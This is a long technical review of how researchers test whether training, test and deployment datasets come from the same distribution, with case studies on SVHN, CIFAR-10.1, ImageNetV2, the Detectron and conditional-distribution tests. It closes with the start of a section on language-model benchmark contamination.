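SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images of digits. Xiao and colleagues randomly drew two non-overlapping subsets from the training set and one from the test set, each with 10,000 images. They computed the FID, which compares the means and covariances of network features, between the two training subsets and then between a training subset and the test subset. If the training and test sets share a distribution, the two distances should be about the same. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five random draws.

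| Dataset | Training vs training | Training vs test |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, official split | 3.309 ± 0.029 | 16.687 ± 0.325 |
| SVHN-Remix | 3.334 ± 0.018 | 3.326 ± 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.196 ± 0.040 | 5.206 ± 0.031 |

FID is usually positive even when two datasets match, so the distance between two training subsets serves as a baseline. For SVHN's official split, the distance from training to test is five times the baseline. For CIFAR-10, it is practically equal to the baseline. Xiao and colleagues pooled SVHN's training and test images, shuffled them and divided them into sets of the original sizes. The excess distance disappeared in this new split, called SVHN-Remix.

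They also tried the Inception Score, another common measure for generated images. It is high when a classifier is confident about each image and predicts a wide variety of classes. The score was 8.507 for SVHN's training images and 8.142 for its test images, a difference smaller than the test score's standard deviation of 0.501. The score depends only on the classifier's predictions, so it can't detect differences between images that don't change those predictions.

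Xiao and colleagues then trained a diffusion model and two VAEs on the official training set. The diffusion model and one of the VAEs had much lower losses on the test images than on the training images. On SVHN-Remix, the training images had slightly lower losses, as expected. But a digit classifier's loss was about the same with either split. Most people use SVHN for classification, which may be why the mismatch went unnoticed for more than a decade.

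### Why overfitting cannot explain the gap

A model usually fits its training images a little better than new ones because it has partly memorized them. This overfitting raises the test loss relative to the training loss, but on SVHN the test loss was lower. Near-copies of training images in the test set would not easily explain the gap either. A copy fits about as well as its original, so copies of typical training images could bring the test loss down to the training loss but not below it.

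The measured gap combines two effects with opposite signs. Suppose that without overfitting, the test loss would be 0.10 BPD below the training loss. Early in training, overfitting might add 0.02 BPD to the test loss, leaving it 0.08 below the training loss. Much later, overfitting might add 0.12, leaving the test loss 0.02 above. The second VAE, which had a simpler network, likewise had a test loss that was below its training loss at first and above it later. The plot by Xiao and colleagues for this model spans only 0.16 BPD, so both gaps were fairly small.

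Comparing the two losses where the curves crossed would have shown no difference. Holding out some of the official training images and comparing the test images with those avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues compared the test images with images the models had trained on, so the gaps they reported probably understate the difference between the datasets.

### Is the test set an easier part of the same range?

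Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test images cover only part of the training images' range, but more densely, and that this part is easier to model. They argue that images outside the training range would have seriously hurt the classifier's performance. A difference in difficulty is plausible because SVHN also comes with 531,131 extra training images that are simpler than the rest.

A difference in the mix of digits does not cause the FID gap. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) gives dataset statistics for most of the training set and for the test set, and the rounded share of each digit differs by at most one percentage point between them. SVHN-Remix provides stronger evidence, because it keeps the official number of images of each digit in both sets. Any difference in the mix therefore remains, but the FID gap disappears.

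The rest of the explanation is less certain. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 give images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own images, so a lower loss does not show that images lie within the training range. If SVHN's test photographs were slightly blurrier than any in the training set, the models would probably fit them better and the Inception features would shift, but a classifier might still read the digits easily. Such a difference in blur would explain all the reported results about as well.

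One could distinguish the two explanations by training a model on the official test set and scoring the official training images. If the test set lacks part of the training range, the model should fit some training images very badly. One could also measure sharpness and file size directly and check whether any test images fall outside the training range.

### What a p-value for SVHN would require

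The study reports no p-value. The two SVHN distances differ by about 41 times the larger standard deviation, but that standard deviation reflects only which images the researchers drew from two fixed datasets. One could get a p-value by pooling the 20,000 images from a training subset and a test subset, repeatedly shuffling the labels "training" and "test", and recomputing the FID after each shuffle. The network has to process each image only once, so 999 shuffles would be feasible, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.001.

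SVHN-Remix is effectively one such shuffle, except that it keeps the digit counts fixed. With only one shuffle, the p-value cannot be below 0.5, however large the gap. But the distances on SVHN-Remix are so close to the baseline that 999 more shuffles would almost certainly all give distances far below 16.7.

Each SVHN image is a crop from a photograph of a whole house number, so several digits can come from the same photograph. These digits share lighting, colour and blur, so the shuffle should keep them together. With around two digits per photograph, this dependence might raise the FID expected from matching sets by perhaps a third, much less than a fivefold increase.

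The same dependence weakens SVHN-Remix. Because Xiao and colleagues shuffled individual images, digits from one photograph can be in both the new training set and the new test set, so the new test loss may be slightly too low. They recommend the new split for tasks other than classification, and for those it still seems better than the official one. No published re-test of SVHN seems to split it by photograph or report a permutation p-value.

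### Near-duplicates in the CIFAR splits

CIFAR-10's official split passes the FID comparison, and classification accuracy also suggests that its training and test sets match. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) held out a fifth of the training set as a new test set and moved the official test images into training. They did this for each fifth with three classifiers. All 15 accuracies were within 0.8 percentage points of the same classifier's accuracy on the official split.

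However, some test images are nearly the same as training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used network features to find each test image's nearest neighbour in the training set, then checked the closest pairs by eye. They counted two images as duplicates if they came from the same camera shot with different colours or cropping, or from different shots that are hard to tell apart. In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one within the test set. In CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104.

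Recht and colleagues found about 800 near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, more than twice as many as Barz and Denzler did. Their search methods may explain much of the difference. Recht and colleagues looked at ten neighbours of each image under two measures of similarity, while Barz and Denzler looked at one neighbour and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

Training and test sets can share a distribution even when some test images have duplicates in the training set. This can happen when a collection that contains duplicates is split randomly. A two-sample test should not reject such a split, but the test accuracy will be too high. ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set and 5.3% on the whole test set. For CIFAR-100, the error rates were 2.9% and 26.1%.

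Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images to make test sets called ciFAIR. The average error rate of six classifiers rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had compared classifiers on the same test sets for years, so some of the apparent progress might have come from tuning models to those particular images. Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets with the original procedures.

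CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. To build a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and gave each common keyword the same share in the new set. The shares matter because images in one class can look very different. The most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber", and a stealth bomber looks quite unlike an airliner. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates according to the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear ones. They then removed near-duplicates, including those of CIFAR-10's own images, which left about 2,000 images. They ran no classifiers on the images until the set was finished.

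For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who selected the images that showed a given class. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who selected it. To build the usual version of ImageNetV2, the researchers chose ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

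Every classifier did worse on the new test sets, as the table of accuracies shows for a few of them.

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
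| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The better models lost less accuracy on the new test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already seen this pattern in a first round of experiments, reported in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). If tuning to the old test sets had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had more chances to tune. The pattern does not rule out tuning that affected every model about equally, but Recht and colleagues think the main cause is a difference in distribution.

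They also ruled out some simpler causes. Chance variation can explain about one percentage point of the drop, and near-duplicates in the old test set explain at most another. CIFAR-10.1 has too few ships, 8% instead of 10%, but a version with equal class sizes gave nearly the same drops. The shortage of ships also doesn't explain why later two-sample tests reject so often on CIFAR-10.1. With 1,021 images per dataset, a test that counted ships perfectly would reject only about 35% of the time, while the best zero-flow tests almost always rejected.

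Recht and colleagues ran an early classifier two-sample test. They trained networks to tell CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10 using 1,600 images from each test set, and the best of four results was 53.1% accuracy on 800 held-out images. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.04 if this were the only result, but as the best of four it is weak evidence. Stronger tests have found a clear difference, so this result mostly reflects the classifier test's low power.

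Barz and Denzler also took their ciFAIR replacements from Tiny Images, so these give a second sample to compare with CIFAR-10.1. They replaced about 325 of CIFAR-10's test images, and ResNet-110 made 51 more errors. It had made almost no errors on the images they removed, so it must have got about 16% of the new ones wrong, against 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1. The same calculation for a wide ResNet gives about 11%, against 10.3% on CIFAR-10.1. Two teams, working separately, therefore chose images on which the networks' error rates were two to three times as high as on CIFAR-10's own. This makes it less likely that CIFAR-10.1 is harder because of one team's preferences. The images that CIFAR-10's makers didn't use may be harder on average, or the original labellers may have been pickier than their instructions suggest.

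People do not seem to find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for classifiers, and their average accuracy was 0.8 points higher on those from CIFAR-10.1.

### Selection bias in ImageNetV2

On ImageNet, the change in accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr photographs. In the usual version, the average selection frequency was 73% and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they sampled images with a selection frequency of at least 70%, the average frequency was 85% and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. With the most frequently selected images, the average frequency was 93% and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The original ImageNet images had an average frequency of 71%, so the usual version looked like the fairest match.

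Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the match was unfair, because about ten workers per image give only a noisy estimate of its selection frequency. Exactly eight of ten workers will select an image about 30% of the time if its true frequency is 80%, and about 12% of the time if it is 60%. If the Flickr pool has three times as many 60% images as 80% images, more than half of those that score eight out of ten are really 60% images. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out many low-frequency images, so an ImageNet photograph with the same score is more likely to have a true frequency that high. Matching the scores therefore puts harder images in the new test set.

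In a simple mathematical version of this argument, the new test set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr distribution. For one plausible choice of settings, the mixture is 71% intended and 29% unfiltered with ten workers per image. With 40 workers per image, the unfiltered share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the ImageNetV2 images were harder to recognize as their class. After correcting for this difference, they estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. A different correction leaves 4.6 points unexplained.

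Their stricter screening of workers could have affected the comparison, so they also checked Recht and colleagues' original ratings. Repeating the matching with five ratings per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected. This is good evidence that noise in the ratings caused much of the drop. It does not explain the drop on CIFAR-10.1, because that dataset's makers did not match selection frequencies. ImageNetV2 also still differs from ImageNet, since the noise explains how that difference arose.

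The size of the difference is less clear. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) sorts the images of ImageNetV2 by whether they resemble ImageNet's and places 8,080 of the 10,000 outside ImageNet's range, but notes that the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. If four fifths of the images were unlike anything in ImageNet, a good test with 1,000 images per dataset should almost always detect the difference, yet the best zero-flow test did so only 63.5% of the time. The paper probably uses a strict cutoff for which images count as resembling ImageNet's.

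### CIFAR-10.1 and synthetic CIFAR images

Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSciDACT*, compared CIFAR-10's test images with CIFAR-10.1 and with CIFAR-5m, about five million synthetic images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10's labelled training images to reduce each image to four numbers, with images of the same class close together. They then fitted a flexible function to estimate how the density of 1,500 images differs from that of 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images. The test statistic is a likelihood ratio, which is large if allowing for a difference greatly improves the fit.

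To learn how large the statistic gets by chance, they randomly split CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images into sets of 8,500 and 1,500, and did this 500 times. They repeated the test with six kernel widths, which determine how fine a difference the function can capture. Physicists report such results in sigma, the standard deviations of a normal distribution. For CIFAR-10.1, the result was about 2.2 sigma with the narrowest width, a p-value of about 0.014, and more than 10 sigma with the wider ones. For CIFAR-5m, the largest result at any width was only about 2.3 sigma.

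The 10-sigma figure relies on extrapolation. With 500 random splits, the smallest directly measurable p-value is about 0.002, or 2.88 sigma. Bright-Thonney and colleagues got the larger values by fitting a standard curve to the 500 results and using its far tail, where they had no data to check the fit. The difference from CIFAR-10.1 is clear, but there is little reason to trust the exact sigma value.

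The four numbers also make this difference unusually easy to find, because the network learned to group images by class, and an image that is hard for it to classify probably falls between the groups. CIFAR-10.1 has many more of these hard images, as the accuracy drops show. The gap may also be slightly larger because some CIFAR-10 test images, but no CIFAR-10.1 images, have near-duplicates in the network's training data.

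The result for CIFAR-5m is weak evidence of a difference. Its value of 2.3 sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, but correcting for the choice among six widths could raise that to about 0.06. By this measure, the synthetic images resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than the real photographs that people chose by hand to imitate it do. This may be because the diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10 itself, while the people had to guess how the original labellers made their judgements. But the four numbers used to describe each image were chosen to separate ten classes, and they leave out most of what an image contains, including fine textures that might distinguish synthetic images from real ones.

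### Newer datasets

Some dataset makers now check their own splits. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in aerial images, compares training and test images within each city. Its checks include a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, an MMD test with 200 images per set, and a comparison of where the images were taken. Five of the six combinations of city and resolution showed no significant mismatch. In the sixth, high-resolution images of Chicago, the test images came from a narrower area than the training ones.

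The classifier check in *ShadowTransfer* flags a split only if the AUROC exceeds 0.7, which is too lenient for large datasets. In a well-known collection of children's chest X-rays, *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found that a classifier could separate the official test set from the training images with an AUROC of 0.697, just under that threshold. The AUROC was 0.503 with shuffled labels and 0.898 when only X-rays of healthy children were used. The study found no near-duplicates between the two sets at its main similarity threshold, but it did find that file properties alone were almost enough to identify pneumonia within the training images and failed on the official test set.

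## Does a detected difference make an evaluation wrong?

Whether a test score can be trusted depends mostly on how well the test set matches the data the model will meet after deployment. If only the training set differs, the model may be worse than it could have been, but the score is still a fair estimate of performance after deployment. If the test set differs from the deployment data, the score may be wrong, by an amount that depends on how the difference affects the model's errors. SVHN's mismatched split hardly affected a digit classifier's loss, whereas accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on ImageNetV2. Even the best zero-flow test missed the difference in distribution on ImageNetV2 more than a third of the time.

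### Statistical and practical significance

Suppose the car company starts compressing its photographs slightly more, which lowers a generative model's average loss by 0.01 BPD and has no effect on pedestrian detection. If losses vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.58 BPD, as they did for the CIFAR-10 diffusion model described earlier, a comparison of average losses detects the change about 7% of the time with 1,000 photographs per dataset. With 100,000, it detects the change about 97% of the time, even though the change is just as harmless.

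Suppose instead that 2% of the later photographs come from a camera with a cracked lens, and the pedestrian detector fails on all of them. If its error rate on the other photographs is 5%, the overall rate rises to 6.9%. About 36% of samples of 50 later photographs contain none from the camera with the cracked lens, so no test could detect the change in those samples. With 50 earlier photographs for comparison, even a permutation test that counted the cracked-lens photographs perfectly would need at least five among the 50 later ones to reject at the 5% level, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

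A p-value is also a poor measure of the size of a difference. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier two-sample test to artificial data with a small shift and with a large one. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the small shift and 64.9% for the large one, but the p-value was 0.012 for both, the smallest value possible with the number of shuffles they used.

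They therefore also report an *effect size*, which measures the size of a difference and does not grow with the sample size. If a classifier separates two equally large datasets with accuracy a, then 2a − 1 is a lower bound on the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The bounds are about 0.06 and 0.30 for the two artificial shifts.

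Total variation distance also limits how much a shift can change a model's error rate. If the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed, a distance of 0.05 between the input distributions can change the error rate by at most 5 percentage points. However, a classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance, so an accuracy near 50% may just mean that the classifier is weak. The KL divergence gives an upper bound, because the distance is at most √(KL/2), with the KL divergence in nats. For images, this bound is rarely useful. A KL divergence of just 0.001 BPD is about 2.1 nats for an image with 3,072 values, which puts the bound above 1, and the distance between any two distributions is at most 1 anyway.

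Showing that a difference is small enough to ignore requires a *test of near-equality*. The company first chooses the smallest change that would matter, say one percentage point in the error rate. The null hypothesis is that the change is at least that large. The company rejects this hypothesis if a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −1 and 1 point. When a change does matter, this test wrongly dismisses it only about 5% of the time.

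Suppose the detector makes errors on 5.0% of 20,000 labelled photographs from the first month and on 5.2% of 20,000 from the second. The interval for the change in error rate runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, so the company can conclude that any change is tolerable. With 200 photographs per month, the interval would be about ten times as wide. An ordinary test would still find no difference, but the company could not tell whether the change is tolerable. If the error rate has not changed, the company needs about 8,100 labelled photographs per month for an 80% chance of showing that any change is tolerable.

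This approach works well for quantities that one can estimate directly, such as an error rate or the share of night scenes, but it is much harder to apply to whole distributions of images. Reshuffling the dataset labels shows how a statistic behaves when the distributions are identical, but not how it behaves when they differ by a tolerable amount. The two-model statistic T may also be small just because the fitted models failed to capture the difference.

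### The Detectron

One can also aim the test at the deployed model. The H-divergence and R-divergence do this through the choice of loss. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead ask whether classifiers that agree on the training data can learn to disagree on the new data. If the new images resemble the training images, a classifier can hardly change its answers on them without also getting worse on the original distribution. If they are unfamiliar, the training data leave the answers open, and disagreement is easy to learn. Their test, the *Detectron*, needs no labels for the new images:

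1. Take the deployed classifier and N new images.
2. Train another classifier of the same kind to predict the training labels correctly but to disagree with the deployed one on the new images. The disagreements get so little weight that all N together count for less than one training example.
3. Set aside the images on which it disagrees and train another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five. Record the share of the new images on which at least one classifier disagrees.
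4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 random sets of N held-out images from the original distribution.
5. Reject if the share for the new images is above the 95th percentile of these 100 shares.

The test counts disagreements on the same images the classifiers were trained to disagree on. This would normally be a serious problem, but the comparison is fair because step 4 does the same with images from the original distribution. Training has to stop early because the classifiers eventually learn to disagree on everything in both cases. A second version of the test uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of the share of disagreements. This entropy is high when the classifiers give conflicting answers.

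Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, on microscope images of tumour tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and on heart-disease records from different countries. The table shows power in percent with 10 and 50 new observations. The classifiers in the ordinary ensembles were not trained to disagree.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 50 | Tumour images: 10 | 50 | Heart records: 10 | 50 |
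|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 | 74 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 32 |
| Class probabilities | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |
| Classifier accuracy | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 15 | 98 |
| Deep kernel | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 | 9 | 27 |
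| H-divergence | 2 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 15 | 37 |

The result on the tumour images is striking because ten images are far too few for most tests. On CIFAR-10.1, the advantage over an ordinary ensemble is small with ten images and clear with 50. Oddly, the rival deep kernel test's power on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 24% to 5% as the sample grew, which suggests that it did not work properly with so few images. Earlier studies had validated this test and the H-divergence test, another rival, only with samples of 200 or more.

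All three shifts substantially reduce the deployed classifier's accuracy, so the results show that the Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones. When other classifiers disagree with the deployed one, they may be the ones that are wrong. Still, there is some evidence that disagreement and error tend to occur together, since the deployed classifier was more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 once the images that caused disagreement were removed.

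Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the choice of model class can also make the Detectron miss harmful shifts. If every classifier of a given kind recognizes pedestrians by the zebra crossing beneath them, they may all agree and all be wrong about a pedestrian on a motorway. If the company can label 400 later photographs, it can estimate an error rate of about 5% directly, to within about 2 percentage points.

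### When labels change but inputs do not

The Detectron, like every test that uses only inputs, cannot detect concept shift, so fresh labels are needed if the meaning of the labels may have changed. If annotators start to count cyclists as pedestrians, and 8% of photographs show a cyclist but no pedestrian, a detector that followed the old rule perfectly now has an error rate of 8%.

Maia Polo and colleagues looked for such changes in Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020. The inputs described people's use of credit, and the label recorded whether they fell 30 days behind on a payment within the next three months. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, a larger share of the total KL divergence came from the labels and their dependence on the inputs. The researchers suspect that relief measures, such as longer payment periods, caused this. A test of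 the inputs alone would not have detected that part of the change.

An ordinary two-sample test on input-label pairs would not isolate such a change, because it would also reject if only the inputs differed. One has to compare labels at the same inputs, and two datasets of photographs rarely share any. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, solve this by fitting to each dataset a *conditional generator*, a model that draws a random label for a given input. Each generator then draws labels for the other dataset's inputs. If labels depend on inputs in the same way in both datasets, the generated labels should look like the real ones.

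Their statistic pairs an observation (x, y) from A with an observation (x′, y′) from B. Write ŷ and ŷ′ for the generated labels. The statistic is the largest absolute value, over smooth functions f, g and h of limited size, of the average of

[f(x, y) − f(x, ŷ)] × [g(x′, y′) − g(x′, ŷ′)] × h(x, x′)

If the null hypothesis holds and the generators are perfect, each bracket averages zero at every input. Multiplying the brackets makes the test less sensitive to imperfect generators. If one generator is slightly wrong, its bracket no longer averages zero, but the other bracket's average is still close to zero, so the product stays small on average. The false-alarm rate approaches the chosen limit in large samples if the product of the two generators' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. This condition is met, for instance, if each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4).

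This guarantee is weaker than a permutation test's. The method also assumes that the inputs in A and B cover the same range, since nobody can compare labels at an input that occurs in only one dataset.

In simulations with 1,000 observations per dataset and 100 input variables whose distributions differed between the datasets, two versions of an earlier test by Hu and Lei had false-alarm rates of 40% and 53% instead of the intended 5%. The two versions of the new test had rates of 4% and 5%. When the noise in B's labels had twice the standard deviation of the noise in A's, the new test's power was 31% or 49%, depending on the generator. With three times the standard deviation, its power was nearly 100%. The new test was much worse at detecting simple shifts. When B's labels were higher by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, its power was below 10%, while a likelihood-ratio version of the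 Hu and Lei test always detected the shift.

Gao and colleagues also tried the test on photographs of faces labelled with age, comparing whole photographs with altered ones, 2,000 per group. The p-values were spread widely when the altered photographs still showed most of the face. More than 75% were below 0.05 when only the four corners remained, and all were close to zero when random noise replaced the photographs. But the method assumes that the two groups share a range of inputs, and noise images and faces hardly do. The last result therefore does not show that the test can separate a change in labels from a change in inputs.

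*Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the easier case in which both labels are available for every input, as when two annotation teams label the same photographs. Its method requires the generators to become accurate eventually, but not at any particular speed. The paper also shows that an ordinary MMD test on the input-label pairs can fail when there are many input variables. All inputs are then about equally far apart, so the kernel assigns them the same similarity and the test compares little more than the overall label distributions.

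In one of their simulations, the second label followed the same rule as the first, except that the effect of the inputs was reversed in a random 40% of cases. With 800 observations and 200 input variables, their test detected the difference 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the best rival and 5% for the MMD test. With one input variable and 20% of cases reversed, their test detected it 16% of the time and the best rival 89%. For a yes-or-no label such as "pedestrian", the company could simply have the new annotators relabel a few hundred old photographs and count the changes.

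### Finding the cause of a rejection

Different causes can produce the same change, and a remedy for the wrong one can make things worse. Suppose a medical classifier flags 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, the classifier flags 18% of all scans. A rise to 26% could mean that the disease has become twice as common, or that a new scanner has raised the share of healthy scans flagged from 10% to about 19%.

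If the disease has become more common, the hospital should raise the classifier's probabilities, for example from 50% to 69%. If the scanner is the cause, the same correction would produce even more false positives. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for label shift when the images have changed can drastically degrade calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Likewise, making images from different scanners look alike does not correct for a change in how common a disease is. The study recommends comparing the classifier's outputs to detect changes in disease frequency, and comparing features from a network trained without labels to detect changes in the images.

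The scores behind a rejection can help identify the images responsible. English and colleagues checked this in their two-dimensional example with three clusters, where about 50 of B's 500 held-out points came from an altered distribution. They ranked B's points by how much better B's denoiser restored them than A's did. The table shows the share of altered points among the top k, where k is the number of altered points in the sample. A random ranking would give 10%.

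| Alteration | Exact denoisers | Fitted denoisers |
|---|---|---|
| New cluster | 99% | 89% |
| Shifted copy of a cluster | 78% | 79% |
| Stretched copy of a cluster | 44% | 38% |

Someone inspecting the top 50 points would therefore find about 45 altered points in the new cluster but only 19 (38%) in the stretched one. The figure reported earlier for the stretched cluster was higher, at 83%, because it comes from comparing one altered point with one unaltered point. In the full list, unaltered points outnumber altered ones by nine to one, so even a small share of them can fill much of the top. The p-value applies to the datasets as a whole, and English and colleagues note that flagging individual points with a known error rate would take a further procedure. If every image changes slightly, for example through stronger compression, there may be no particular group of images to find.

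Lu and colleagues looked for groups of similar examples instead. They worked with the ride-hailing company DiDi and compared driving scenarios recorded by test cars running the same software version. An encoder first reduced each scenario to 64 numbers. A classifier could then distinguish scenarios from different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy, and scenarios from different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. These accuracies imply lower bounds of about 0.07 and 0.33 on the total variation distance.

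For the comparison between weeks, they averaged the classifier's predictions over each scenario's nearest neighbours and flagged areas where the average was far from one half. The flagged scenarios suggested several causes: the test routes contained more U-turns, large vehicles cut in more often, and temporary roadworks made the cars slow down. These are much more useful to an engineer than a p-value, but finding them depends on the encoder. With one that produced 128 numbers instead of 64, the classifier still detected a difference, but the search found no areas to flag.

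### Choosing a remedy

If the datasets contain the same kinds of data in different proportions, *reweighting* can correct the score. Suppose the detector's error rate is 4% by day and 9% by night. A test set with 30% night scenes gives an error rate of 5.5%, but if 45% of scenes in deployment are at night, the true rate is 6.25%. Weighting each night scene by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 and each day scene by 0.55/0.70 ≈ 0.79 corrects the test score to 6.25% without new photographs.

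Reweighting works badly for data that are rare in the test set. If only 1% of the test photographs were night scenes, 1,000 photographs would contain about ten, each with a weight of 45. The corrected error rate would be about as precise as one measured on 35 deployment photographs. If the test set has no night scenes, no weights can help. Taking the weights from the likelihood ratios of image models is risky for a similar reason. A difference of 20 bits between two images' log-likelihood ratios makes one weight about a million times the other.

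Lu and colleagues avoid such extremes by giving all scenarios in a flagged area the same weight and capping it. On artificial data, this reduced the error in an estimated rate from 6.3 to 1.8 percentage points. On road data, they reweighted one week's scenarios to predict how often passengers would have an uncomfortable ride in two later weeks. The predictions were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the actual rates. Reweighting works only if scenarios with the same features are equally likely to cause discomfort in each week, so it would fail if, for instance, the cars' brakes had worn in a way the features did not capture.

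Reweighting can also improve the model itself. Maia Polo and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST and applied it to mixtures of MNIST and USPS, a dataset of digits from US mail. Their tests found a clear change in the images but none in how the labels depended on them. They therefore reweighted the training images to resemble each mixture, and a classifier trained on the reweighted images predicted better than the original.

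Re-splitting the data at random, as in SVHN-Remix, makes a comparison of training and test losses meaningful again. It is a good remedy if the split was meant to be random, but not if the difference reflects real conditions. If a company mixed photographs from both months, its datasets would match, but the test score would estimate performance on the mixture rather than on next month's roads. Re-splitting also means that new scores can't be compared with published ones.

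*Reporting by subgroup* requires less guesswork. With separate error rates for day and night, a reader can calculate the overall rate for a different mix. However, each subgroup's rate is less precise because it is based on fewer examples. If 30% of a test set of 400 photographs are night scenes, there are only 120 of them, and a 9% error rate on those is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Subgroups also help only if they are the right ones, and tracing a rejection to examples can help identify them.

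If the new data are of an unfamiliar kind, it is usually best to collect and label more of them. Ginsberg and colleagues caution against using a test only to decide where not to deploy a model. In one of their examples, a model was trained only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of other people. Withholding the model would leave those people without the service, but more varied training data could make it work for them.

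A mismatch can also be deliberate. Testing a tumour classifier on images from a hospital that supplied no training data shows whether it works in a new hospital, which a random split cannot show. The car company might keep a fixed set of photographs taken in heavy snow and report the score on it separately from the score on a random sample of recent photographs. A two-sample test should find that the snow set is different, but this is no reason to replace it.

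## Can model fit show whether a text test set resembles a language model's training data?

A language model's loss on a test set does not by itself show how closely the test set resembles the training data. A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict or that the model has memorized the test items. Separating these explanations requires comparing the loss with the model's loss on other text, such as newly written problems or the same problems in a different order. If the two texts are poorly matched, the comparison can mislead, as it has in much of the research on detecting training data.

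### What the loss on a benchmark contains

A language model is a generative model of text that assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Researchers usually report the average negative log-likelihood per token.

For text the model has not seen, the average loss is the entropy of the text plus its KL divergence from the model. The entropy reflects how hard the text is to predict, and the KL divergence is smaller if the model was trained on similar text. If the model has memorized items in the test set, the loss can be lower still, even below the entropy, because the model was fitted to those particular items.

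A language model can have the same loss on several benchmarks for different reasons, and the loss alone doesn't show which reason applies. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.2 nats per token on each of three benchmarks. The first has an entropy of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.3. The second is easier but less familiar, with an entropy and a KL divergence of 0.6 each. The model has memorized half the items in the third, and its loss is 0.9 on those and 1.5 on the rest.

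If the training corpus is public, one can compare samples of it with the benchmark directly, for example with a classifier two-sample test. But a set of school mathematics problems is obviously not a random sample of the web, so we would learn little from rejecting the null hypothesis. It is more useful to check whether the corpus contains similar problems, or the same ones. Many companies keep their corpora secret, and then the main evidence is the trained model.

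### Three versions of a mathematics benchmark

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, divided into official training and test sets. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, measured the losses of 14 language models on both sets and on a reference set of similar problems written by GPT-4. They then computed two differences for each model:

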